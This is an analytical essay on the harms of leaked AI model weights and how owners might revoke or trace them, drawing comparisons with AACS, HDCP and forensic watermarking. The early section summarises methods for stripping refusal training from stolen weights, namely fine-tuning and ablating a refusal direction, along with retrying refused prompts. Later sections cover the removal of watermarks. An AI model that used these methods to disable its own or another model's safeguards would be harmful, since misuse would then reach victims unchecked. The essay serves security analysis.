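A leaked film does most of its harm by taking sales from its owner. A leaked model can also help people write malicious software or commit fraud, and the victims may have no connection to the developer. This harm continues after the developer sells a better model, because the people misusing the old one would not have bought either version.

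Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor requests, ban accounts or withdraw the model. AISI describes the result as a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" for models with dangerous capabilities. It was writing about models that developers publish deliberately, but the same is true of a leaked model that anyone can download.

Some safeguards are in the weights themselves. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and a stolen copy keeps this training. However, someone who has the weights can fine-tune the refusals away. In 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues did this to Meta's Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights, using one GPU and less than $200.

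It is also possible to remove refusals without further training. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues gave 13 open models a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and recorded the lists of numbers that passed between the layers. They averaged the recordings for each set and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, r, along which the model's internal state moves when it is about to refuse. If r has length one, they could change each table of weights W that writes to that state into

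W′ = W − r rᵀW.

This removes the part of the layer's output that lies along r. Afterwards the models rarely refused, and most of their other abilities were nearly unchanged. AISI needed less effort with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The model occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

Removing refusals only gives access to what a model has already learned. A developer can make misuse harder by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, since the thief would then have to find that material and teach it to the model. But the leaked weights are still a good starting point for people who want to add new abilities, and they can publish the result as a separate model. That model has a different name and different weights, so a search for exact copies of the leaked file will not find it.

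### Whether the harm is permanent

In June 2023, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta about the leak of its LLaMA model, expressing concern about spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment (Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2023). MediaPost's *Senators Question Meta Over 'Unrestrained' AI Release* quotes their argument that such models, once public, "will always be available to bad actors". The file will remain available, but whether the leak keeps adding to the harm depends on what criminals could have used instead and how well their targets can defend themselves.

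If an equally capable open model comes out L months after the leak, criminals can use that model from then on. Suppose that the leaked model adds an amount of harm m each month until then. The total added by the leak is

m × L,

even if people keep the leaked file for ever. With the lags measured for hacking, L would be about four to seven months for a model that leaked on the day of its release. Price may shorten the period a little more. On tasks that both models reliably solved, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28. These are the prices that developers charge their customers, so they do not show what a thief would pay to run Opus, but few criminals would go on running a large stolen model when a much cheaper one did the job.

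This reply assumes that a comparable open model will arrive on the usual schedule. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability it saw in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. An open developer might also decide a model is too dangerous to publish. In either case, L could be much longer than past lags suggest. If open developers learned from the stolen model, the leak might also shorten later lags and bring forward the misuse of future models.

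A few months can also matter a great deal. AISI treats the lag as a period in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. If the weights of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back from the public, had leaked in the first week, attackers would have had the model almost as soon as defenders did. Some of the resulting harm, such as the theft of medical records, could be permanent even if the model was soon out of date.

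Defences may keep improving after an open model arrives. If they halve the monthly harm every g months, the total harm from a permanently available model approaches

m × g / log 2,

where log is the natural logarithm. For g = 12, an invented figure, this comes to about 17 months' worth of harm at the original rate. A model can therefore be available for ever and still do a limited amount of damage.

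The evidence that defences improve this steadily is mixed. Software companies can fix a flaw and send the fix to millions of users, after which attacks that relied on the flaw stop working. But in October 2026 Epoch AI reported on an experiment in which GLM 5.3 developed attacks from security fixes for the Firefox browser that developers had published but not yet sent to users. According to Epoch AI, the model produced working attacks on six releases, and each attack needed only one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 to develop. Those attacks should fail once users install the update, so in this case defenders have to shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it.

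Open models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. In the same article, Papadatos, who opposes publishing dangerous capabilities, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital cannot do. Both may be right about different targets, since a large technology company can probably defend itself against old models, while a small hospital may remain vulnerable to them for years.

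For most kinds of digital crime, a leak probably adds harm for months or a few years. The case for permanent harm is stronger for biological weapons, because human bodies can't be patched like software, and vaccines and better detection take much longer to develop than a browser fix. If a leaked model gave people a dangerous biological ability that no open model offered, the added risk could last until someone published an equivalent model or society developed a defence.

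A state that keeps a stolen model to itself creates a narrower risk, because ordinary criminals gain nothing. But the state can use the model for as long as it remains useful, and a developer that has not noticed the theft cannot warn anyone to prepare.

### Three leaked models

The best-known weight leaks involved models that were not far ahead of those people could already download. These leaks are therefore better evidence of how a leaked model spreads and becomes outdated than of the harm a frontier model could do.

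Anlatan's subscription service, NovelAI, launched an image generator in early October 2022, built by training the open model Stable Diffusion on anime pictures. Within days an intruder had broken into its code repositories, and the weights and source code were circulating on the internet. The stolen model was a hosted one, and nearly all of its commercial life was still ahead.

Anlatan sent takedown notices, and complained in one to GitHub that it had twice caught the same user distributing its model and code. Derivatives were harder to stop. Many users believed that Anything V3, a popular anime model from later that year, contained leaked NovelAI weights. A user's post on Hugging Face, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, accuses the model's publisher of this and quotes a notice about leaked files on Google Drive, but it does not prove where the weights came from. NovelAI stayed in business and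 moved on to newer models, including one in November 2023 built on a later version of Stable Diffusion. People could still use the leaked version for free, but it was no longer the product NovelAI was selling.

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and offered it to approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the whole family of models on the message board 4chan. *Runaway LLaMA* gives their sizes as 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights and reports that LLaMA beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on all 20 tasks tested. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal later complained that Meta seemed to have done minimal vetting of applicants (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

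Derivatives followed within weeks. The programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that ran LLaMA on an ordinary laptop. Researchers at Stanford spent less than $600 training the smallest model to follow instructions and called the result Alpaca. Another group trained a version called Vicuna on conversations with ChatGPT. Because Meta's licence did not allow them to distribute LLaMA, Vicuna's makers first published only the differences between their weights and Meta's. Anyone with a copy of LLaMA, leaked or authorised, could add the two sets of numbers together to get Vicuna.

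Meta asked GitHub to remove a tool for downloading the weights, but it did not become more secretive. VentureBeat reported that after the senators' letter, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, declined to comment but reaffirmed the company's commitment to open science. In July 2023, less than five months after the leak, Meta released Llama 2, a better model that most companies could use commercially without paying, which left little reason to want the stolen version. A Google engineer had argued in an internal memo that May that Meta was the one clear winner from the leak, because so many outsiders were improving its model for free. There is no good public estimate of how much of the crime the senators feared came from LLaMA, and criminals soon had better free models to choose from.

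The Mistral leak came through a partner. In January 2024 a model called Miqu appeared on 4chan and Hugging Face, and users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's commercial models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it, VentureBeat reported. The copy was quantised and carried a watermark. Mensch said it was an old model that Mistral had trained from Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers.

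According to The Decoder, users found that Miqu still matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open model at the time, on most tests, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better. Mistral does not seem to have tried hard to suppress it. One commenter in *Ethical issue(s)*, a discussion on the leaked model's Hugging Face page, wrote that the company "seems to not care". Users merged Miqu with other models and trained new versions of it, some of which became popular for writing fiction. Mistral launched a stronger commercial model, Mistral Large, less than a month after the leak, and in July 2024 it published the weights of that model's successor for research use.

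## Revoking keys and tracing a leak

Mistral had no way to switch Miqu off once it had leaked. After the first AACS breaks, Schneier (2007) noted in *More AACS Cracking* that the makers of Blu-ray and HD DVD, which both used AACS, had expected such breaks and built in ways to recover security for future films. Because this recovery covered only future films, a similar approach would not help an AI developer secure weights that had already leaked.

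### The Media Key Block

Suppose AACS LA has issued keys for two billion players and somebody extracts the keys from one of them. New discs have to work in every player except that one. Encrypting the AACS Media Key separately for each remaining player would take about 34 GB, most of a two-layer Blu-ray disc. AACS LA cannot send out new keys instead, because many players never go online. *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, 2001) calls such a player stateless, meaning it has only its factory keys and whatever is on the disc.

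The subset-difference scheme treats the players as the leaves of a tree that splits in two at every level, with a key at every branching point and leaf. From its device keys, a player can calculate every key in the tree except those on the path from its leaf up to the root. Every other player can therefore calculate the key at that leaf. To revoke a player, AACS LA encrypts the AACS Media Key under that player's leaf key and puts the 16-byte result in the Media Key Block on new discs.

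Revoking a key higher up the tree shuts out every player beneath it, which is useful if the keys of a whole product line have leaked. To revoke scattered players, AACS LA uses smaller trees inside the large one, each with its own keys. An entry then covers all the players under one branch except those under a smaller branch. If the keys of players 3 and 6 out of eight have leaked, two entries are enough, one for players 1 to 4 except 3 and one for players 5 to 8 except 6.

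A player handles the block as follows:

1. It searches the list for a group that includes it.
2. It takes the stored device key that lies above the right point in the tree and works downwards with a one-way function. At each step, the function turns one key into three: a key for the left branch, a key for the right branch and a "processing key".
3. It uses the processing key at the right point to decrypt the group's entry, which gives it the AACS Media Key.

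A revoked player finds no group that includes it, and AACS LA requires it to treat itself as revoked. It cannot use another group's entry, because the one-way function derives keys only down the tree. Naor and colleagues proved that pooling the keys of all the revoked players does not help either, as long as the underlying cipher is secure.

The subset-difference scheme needs at most 2r − 1 encrypted keys to revoke r players. Revoking 1,000 players therefore takes up to 1,999 keys of 16 bytes each, or about 32 KB, plus a few bytes to identify each group. AACS LA gives an average of 1.28 keys per revocation, which would reduce the total to about 20 KB. A simpler scheme from the same paper needs up to r log₂(N/r) keys, where N is the number of players, or about 337 KB in this example. In one comparison using three megabytes on a DVD-Audio disc, an older system could revoke about 10,000 players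 and the subset-difference scheme 250,000.

The drawback is that each player needs more storage. With a single tree for 2³¹ players, about two billion, each player would have to store 497 device keys. AACS reduces this to 253 (22 × 23 / 2) by dividing the players among 512 trees of 22 levels each. Its discs therefore need at least 512 entries, or 8 KB, even before AACS LA has revoked any players.

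### The leaks of 2006 and 2007

In December 2006 a hobbyist called muslix64 published a program that could decrypt an HD DVD once the user had its title key. muslix64 had found title keys in the memory of a software player, but each one decrypted only one film. In February 2007 another hobbyist, arnezami, published a processing key that could decrypt every disc on sale. According to Freedom to Tinker's *AACS* (2007), a post on a blog by Princeton computer scientists, this was possible because all the discs listed the same 512 processing keys, and any one of those keys was enough to decrypt them.

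AACS LA could have revoked the affected players at once, but Freedom to Tinker's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) points out that honest customers could not then have played new discs. The software makers first had to rewrite their programs to hide the keys better, which took months. Studios reportedly postponed some releases while they waited. Customers then got new keys through what AACS LA called a "straightforward online update", and discs made after 23 April 2007 did not work with the old software. The journalist Jon Healey, quoted by EFF, a digital rights group, called revocation "a blunt instrument" because it affected every user of two popular programs, whether or not they had copied anything.

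Renewal worked as designed. The leaked keys did not open the new discs, and nobody had to buy a new player. But SlySoft, a company that sold copying software, could copy the first of those discs five days before they reached the shops. Later rounds went as follows:

| Version of the block | First discs | Broken | Protection lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2006 | February 2007 | 10 months |
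| 3 | 22 May 2007 | 17 May 2007 | No time |
| 7 | 6 April 2008 | 11 April 2008 | 5 days |
| 8 | 26 August 2008 | 26 August 2008 | Less than a day |
| 9 | About 3 September 2008 | 20 March 2009 | 6 months |
| 12 | 9 October 2008 | 6 April 2009 | 6 months |

The dates for versions 9 and 12 are when hobbyists announced their results, so commercial copying programs may have been faster.

If attackers need a weeks to break a new version and AACS LA needs b weeks to replace it, new discs are safe for a fraction

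a / (a + b)

of the time. Freedom to Tinker guessed in April 2007 that attackers would need about three weeks. If AACS LA took twelve weeks to respond (an invented figure), new discs would be safe a fifth of the time. Freedom to Tinker's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) estimates that AACS LA could not get b below several weeks, because factories have to press the discs and ship them. Attackers could also reduce a to nothing by extracting keys from several players and holding some back until AACS LA had revoked the others.

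Even so, three weeks of protection are valuable for a film that earns most of its money early. AACS LA was still issuing new versions in 2022.

### The HDCP master key

Renewal failed completely in High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), Intel's system for encrypting the signal between a player and a television. Each device has 40 secret keys and a public number 40 bits long, half of them ones. When two devices connect, each adds up those of its own secret keys that correspond to ones in the other's number. Both arrive at the same total because Intel's licensing company calculated all the secret keys from one master table, M. If a and b are the two public numbers, written as lists of zeros and ones, the devices' secret keys are Ma and Mb, and the symmetry of M ensures that

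b · (Ma) = a · (Mb).

These calculations use only addition, so anyone with the keys of about 40 suitable devices can solve simultaneous equations for M. Scott Crosby and four colleagues warned of this in 2001. In September 2010, someone anonymously published the master table, and Intel confirmed it was genuine. Researchers at Stony Brook University later recovered it themselves from 41 monitors.

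HDCP revokes devices by putting a list of banned public numbers on new discs. A pirate who has M can make a valid new device whenever the list bans the old one, and with about 138 billion possible numbers, a longer list could not fix this. Intel's licensing company had already introduced a second version of HDCP with standard ciphers, but millions of older televisions could not use it.

AACS avoids this weakness because it derives device keys with one-way functions, so combining them does not reveal the keys above them. However, a leak of AACS LA's own master keys would do similar damage, because revocation cannot fix a leak of the secret used to generate replacement keys.

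### Security code on the disc

Kocher and colleagues wanted each disc to carry security code that would renew more than the keys. This small program runs on a simulated computer inside the player and decides whether to decrypt the film. It can check the player's model, software version and history, and the type of screen attached. On a PC, it can also look for known copying software. It can have the player use its keys, but cannot read them. A processor running a million instructions a second with 128 KB of memory would be enough, which was modest even in 2003.

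This gives a studio a milder way to respond to a flawed player than revoking it. For example, the player might show new films at standard resolution until its owner installs an update. Blu-ray adopted a version of this design, called BD+. SlySoft announced in March 2008 that it had defeated BD+. Studios then released discs with revised code, which SlySoft also had to defeat.

### What a model's owner can revoke

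All these methods protect films that the studio has not yet released. Naor and Naor, in *Protecting Cryptographic Keys*, describe the aim as preventing leaked keys "from decrypting future content". WinDVD's old keys still opened every disc sold before April 2007, but without revocation they would have opened later discs too. A studio that keeps releasing films still benefits from renewal even if all its old ones have been copied.

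A stolen model does not unlock the developer's next one, so the developer does not need to revoke it to protect the next. But the thief may be able to get in the same way again, through a stolen password, an unpatched flaw or a bribed employee. Cancelling a stolen password is therefore like revoking a device key with a new Media Key Block. Both protect later releases, but copies already stolen keep working.

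Security teams also replace encryption keys, which they call key rotation. The benefit depends on what the thief already has:

| The thief has | Effect of re-encrypting the weights under a new key |
|---|---|
| The old key only | The key is useless once the owner has removed every copy encrypted under it |
| An encrypted copy only | None on that copy, which stays locked while the old key is secret |
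| The old key and an encrypted copy | None on that copy |
| Readable weights | None on that copy |

At 5 GB a second, one processor core could re-encrypt 3.6 TB of weights in 12 minutes. Finding every backup that still uses the old key is harder. Many storage systems encrypt the file under one key and that key under a second, then replace only the second when they rotate keys. This takes almost no time, but it does not help if the thief has the first key.

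If the thief has only an encrypted copy of the weights, the owner can re-encrypt its own files with a new key and destroy the old one. Nobody can then decrypt the stolen copy, which is the closest an owner can come to recalling a model.

Retraining does not disable stolen weights, just as reshooting a film does not stop leaked copies from playing. A developer can train a successor, which may make the stolen model less valuable, but the old weights still produce the same answers. Training a replacement of the same quality from scratch could also cost tens of millions of dollars.

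### Responding in each setting

A host can act within minutes. It can cancel passwords, disconnect a group of servers, ban accounts and install patches without waiting for customers. If a theft is under way, disconnecting the servers leaves the thief with only part of the file. If someone is misusing the model through the service, the host can withdraw access or change the safeguards for every user at once. AACS LA, by comparison, had to wait for new discs to reach the shops and for customers to update their players.

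In the partner setting, remote attestation can give the developer some of this control. Before releasing the key to the weights, the developer's key service can reject a machine with outdated software or a processor whose attestation key has leaked. This works much like a Media Key Block, but the developer can update the rules at any time. Refusing the key does not stop a server that has already decrypted the weights, unless the software in its protected area needs repeated permission to keep running. The connected version of Gemini needs a constant connection for attestation, so it could support this requirement. An air-gapped server has no connection through which the developer could stop it. The developer could make the key expire, but the customer would then have to bring in a renewal by hand, and the server would need a clock that the customer could not set back.

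Refusing vulnerable machines can hurt honest partners, as revocation hurt honest users of WinDVD. AMD planned no fix after TEE.fail and the related attacks on server memory. A developer that rejected every processor open to such attacks would cut off all partners using one, though most had done nothing wrong.

The developer can send phones and laptops an update that deletes or replaces the old model. An ordinary user will probably get the update, but someone who has copied the file to another folder keeps a working model, and the developer cannot count such copies.

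### Finding the leaked key

AACS LA can revoke a key only if it knows which player the key came from. Traitor tracing is a way to find out. Suppose investigators obtain a pirate player that decrypts new discs. Naor and colleagues showed how to identify the keys inside it without opening it:

1. The investigators write a test disc that divides all players into m groups, with one entry for each group.
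2. They replace the entries with random numbers, one group after another, and record how often the pirate player still works.
3. The player works with probability p at the start and never works at the end. Somewhere in between, replacing one entry must lower the probability by at least p/m. That entry's group contains a leaked key.
4. They split that group in two and repeat the test.

Each split leaves at most about two thirds of the players in either part, so finding one leaked player among two billion takes at most about 53 splits. The process can also end earlier, with a disc that honest players can decrypt but the pirate player cannot. This is nearly as useful, because the studio can encrypt its films the same way. The method assumes that investigators can reset the pirate player so that it does not detect the tests and shut down.

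AACS had tracing features in 2007 but hardly used them. Freedom to Tinker reported finding no discs with sequence keys, the main tracing feature. Since every disc used the same 512 processing keys, the key arnezami leaked narrowed the source only to about 0.2 per cent of players. Using different sets of keys on different discs would have narrowed it further and stopped one key from decrypting every disc. AACS LA had other clues in this case, because the hobbyists discussed on a public forum which programs they were using.

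The signets of Dwork and colleagues are keys that customers are reluctant to share. In *Efficient Trace and Revoke Schemes*, Naor and Pinkas combined such keys with tracing and revocation, aiming to let the publisher revoke a key without making the customer's personal data public.

### Marking a film

Once a pirate has decrypted a film, the keys no longer identify its source, so the studio needs a mark in the picture itself. Kocher and colleagues proposed putting two slightly different versions of some frames on each disc, encrypted under different keys. Each player can decrypt only one version of each of these frames, so the combination of versions in the decrypted film identifies the player. The studio can read this combination even from a poor recording.

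The pirate does not know which frames have two versions or how the versions differ, and only the studio needs a detector for this forensic watermark. This makes the mark much harder to remove than one that every recorder has to recognise. If a recorder contains a detector, a pirate can take it apart, then make small changes to the film until the detector no longer responds.

Pirates can fight back by comparing copies from several players and mixing them. Suppose k pirates do this, and each version of a marked frame goes to a random half of all N players. For any innocent group of k players, the chance that a particular frame clears the whole group is 2⁻ᵏ, since all k must have received the other version. After p marked frames, the expected number of innocent groups still under suspicion is roughly

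(1 − 2⁻ᵏ)ᵖ × Nᵏ / k!

Kocher and colleagues give the example of a 90-minute film with 1,620 marked frames, 1 per cent of the total. If four pirates among a billion players combine their copies, the expected number of wrong groups is below 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the studio can identify all four. With ten pirates, the studio would need nearly 200,000 marked frames to get that number below one by the same formula, but the film has only 162,000 frames in total. Later codes are much shorter, growing roughly with the square of the number of pirates, but large groups are still harder to trace than small ones.

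### Marking the weights

Weights can carry a forensic watermark because small changes to them barely affect the model's answers. To store one bit, the owner secretly chooses R weights and randomly assigns each a plus or minus sign. If the bit is one, the owner adds a small amount γ to the weights assigned a plus and subtracts γ from those assigned a minus. If the bit is zero, the owner does the reverse. To read the bit, the owner multiplies each chosen weight by its assigned sign and adds up the results.

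Brown and colleagues set γ = 6σ/√R, where σ is the typical spread of the weights in the layer. In the simplest case, the mark adds R × γ = 6σ√R to the total, while the ordinary weights mostly cancel out, leaving random noise of about σ√R. The mark is therefore about six times as strong as the noise, although with a million chosen weights each one moves by only 0.6 per cent of σ. An owner who still has the original file can remove most of the noise by subtracting the original weights first.

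The researchers put a 128-bit message in one layer to record when and where the owner had made that copy. They added an error-correcting code and kept the mark away from the directions in which a sample training step would have moved the weights. This took a tenth of a second on one GPU. They then fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens at a range of learning rates. Fewer than 3 per cent of the raw bits changed, and the code recovered the message without error.

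That is good evidence that the mark survives light fine-tuning by a thief who doesn't know about it, but Brown and colleagues did not test deliberate removal. A thief who had compressed the model before stealing it would also do much more training to repair it. In Brown and colleagues' compression experiment, repairing a 1.5-billion-weight model took a billion tokens, more than 800 times as many as the watermark test used.

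Earlier marks did badly against deliberate removal. In 2023 Yifan Yan and colleagues defeated nine published schemes by adding dummy neurons to marked networks and rearranging the neurons, so that the detectors checked the wrong places for the mark. The networks' outputs stayed the same. An owner with the original weights might undo a simple rearrangement by matching the rows of the two files, but a thief can make this harder by also adding noise and training the network further. Distillation removes this kind of mark because it trains a new network with its own weights.

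The thief may also offer the model as a service, so that the owner sees only its answers. To prepare for this, the owner can train the model to answer secret questions in unusual ways that only the owner would expect. In 2025 Anshul Nasery and colleagues trained 24,576 such question-and-answer pairs into a Llama model with 8 billion weights without noticeably reducing its abilities. An owner could put a different selection of pairs into each customer's copy, then ask a suspected service the secret questions to find out whose copy it was using.

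Customers could collude here too, by running several copies and suppressing any answer on which the copies disagreed. Suppose each copy contains a random half of the pairs. Four colluders would share about 1,536 pairs, which would still work and point to that group, but ten would share only about 24. Removal is a more immediate problem. Later in 2025, Nasery and others tested ten recent schemes of this general kind and bypassed all of them while keeping the models useful.

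### Who has reason to fear a mark

Tracing suits the partner setting best because there are few copies, the developer knows who received each one, and marking a layer takes a fraction of a second. An employee who posts a model online risks being fired and sued, and the employer risks losing access to later models. These risks do not deter everyone, since Miqu leaked despite carrying a watermark.

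Inside a developer's own data centres, a mark could narrow a leak to one site and a short period, and access logs might then identify an employee. By changing the mark every day, the developer could tell roughly how long a piece-by-piece theft had taken. These clues would also help the developer find and fix the weakness, even if it could not pursue the culprit.

Marking the weights sent to phones and laptops is less practical. Google would have to prepare a separate file for each of hundreds of millions of devices, or send every device two versions of some weights and let it decrypt only one version of each, as Kocher and colleagues proposed for films. The second method works only if the device can keep its keys from its owner. Few users are likely to face legal action over a small model that comes free with a browser, so a mark would not deter them much.

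A mark identifies which copy leaked, but not necessarily who stole it. If an intruder steals a bank's copy, the mark identifies the bank. An anonymous criminal in a country that will not cooperate with investigators has little to fear from a mark. An intelligence service has even less to fear, because it can run the model in secret and the owner may never get a copy to examine.
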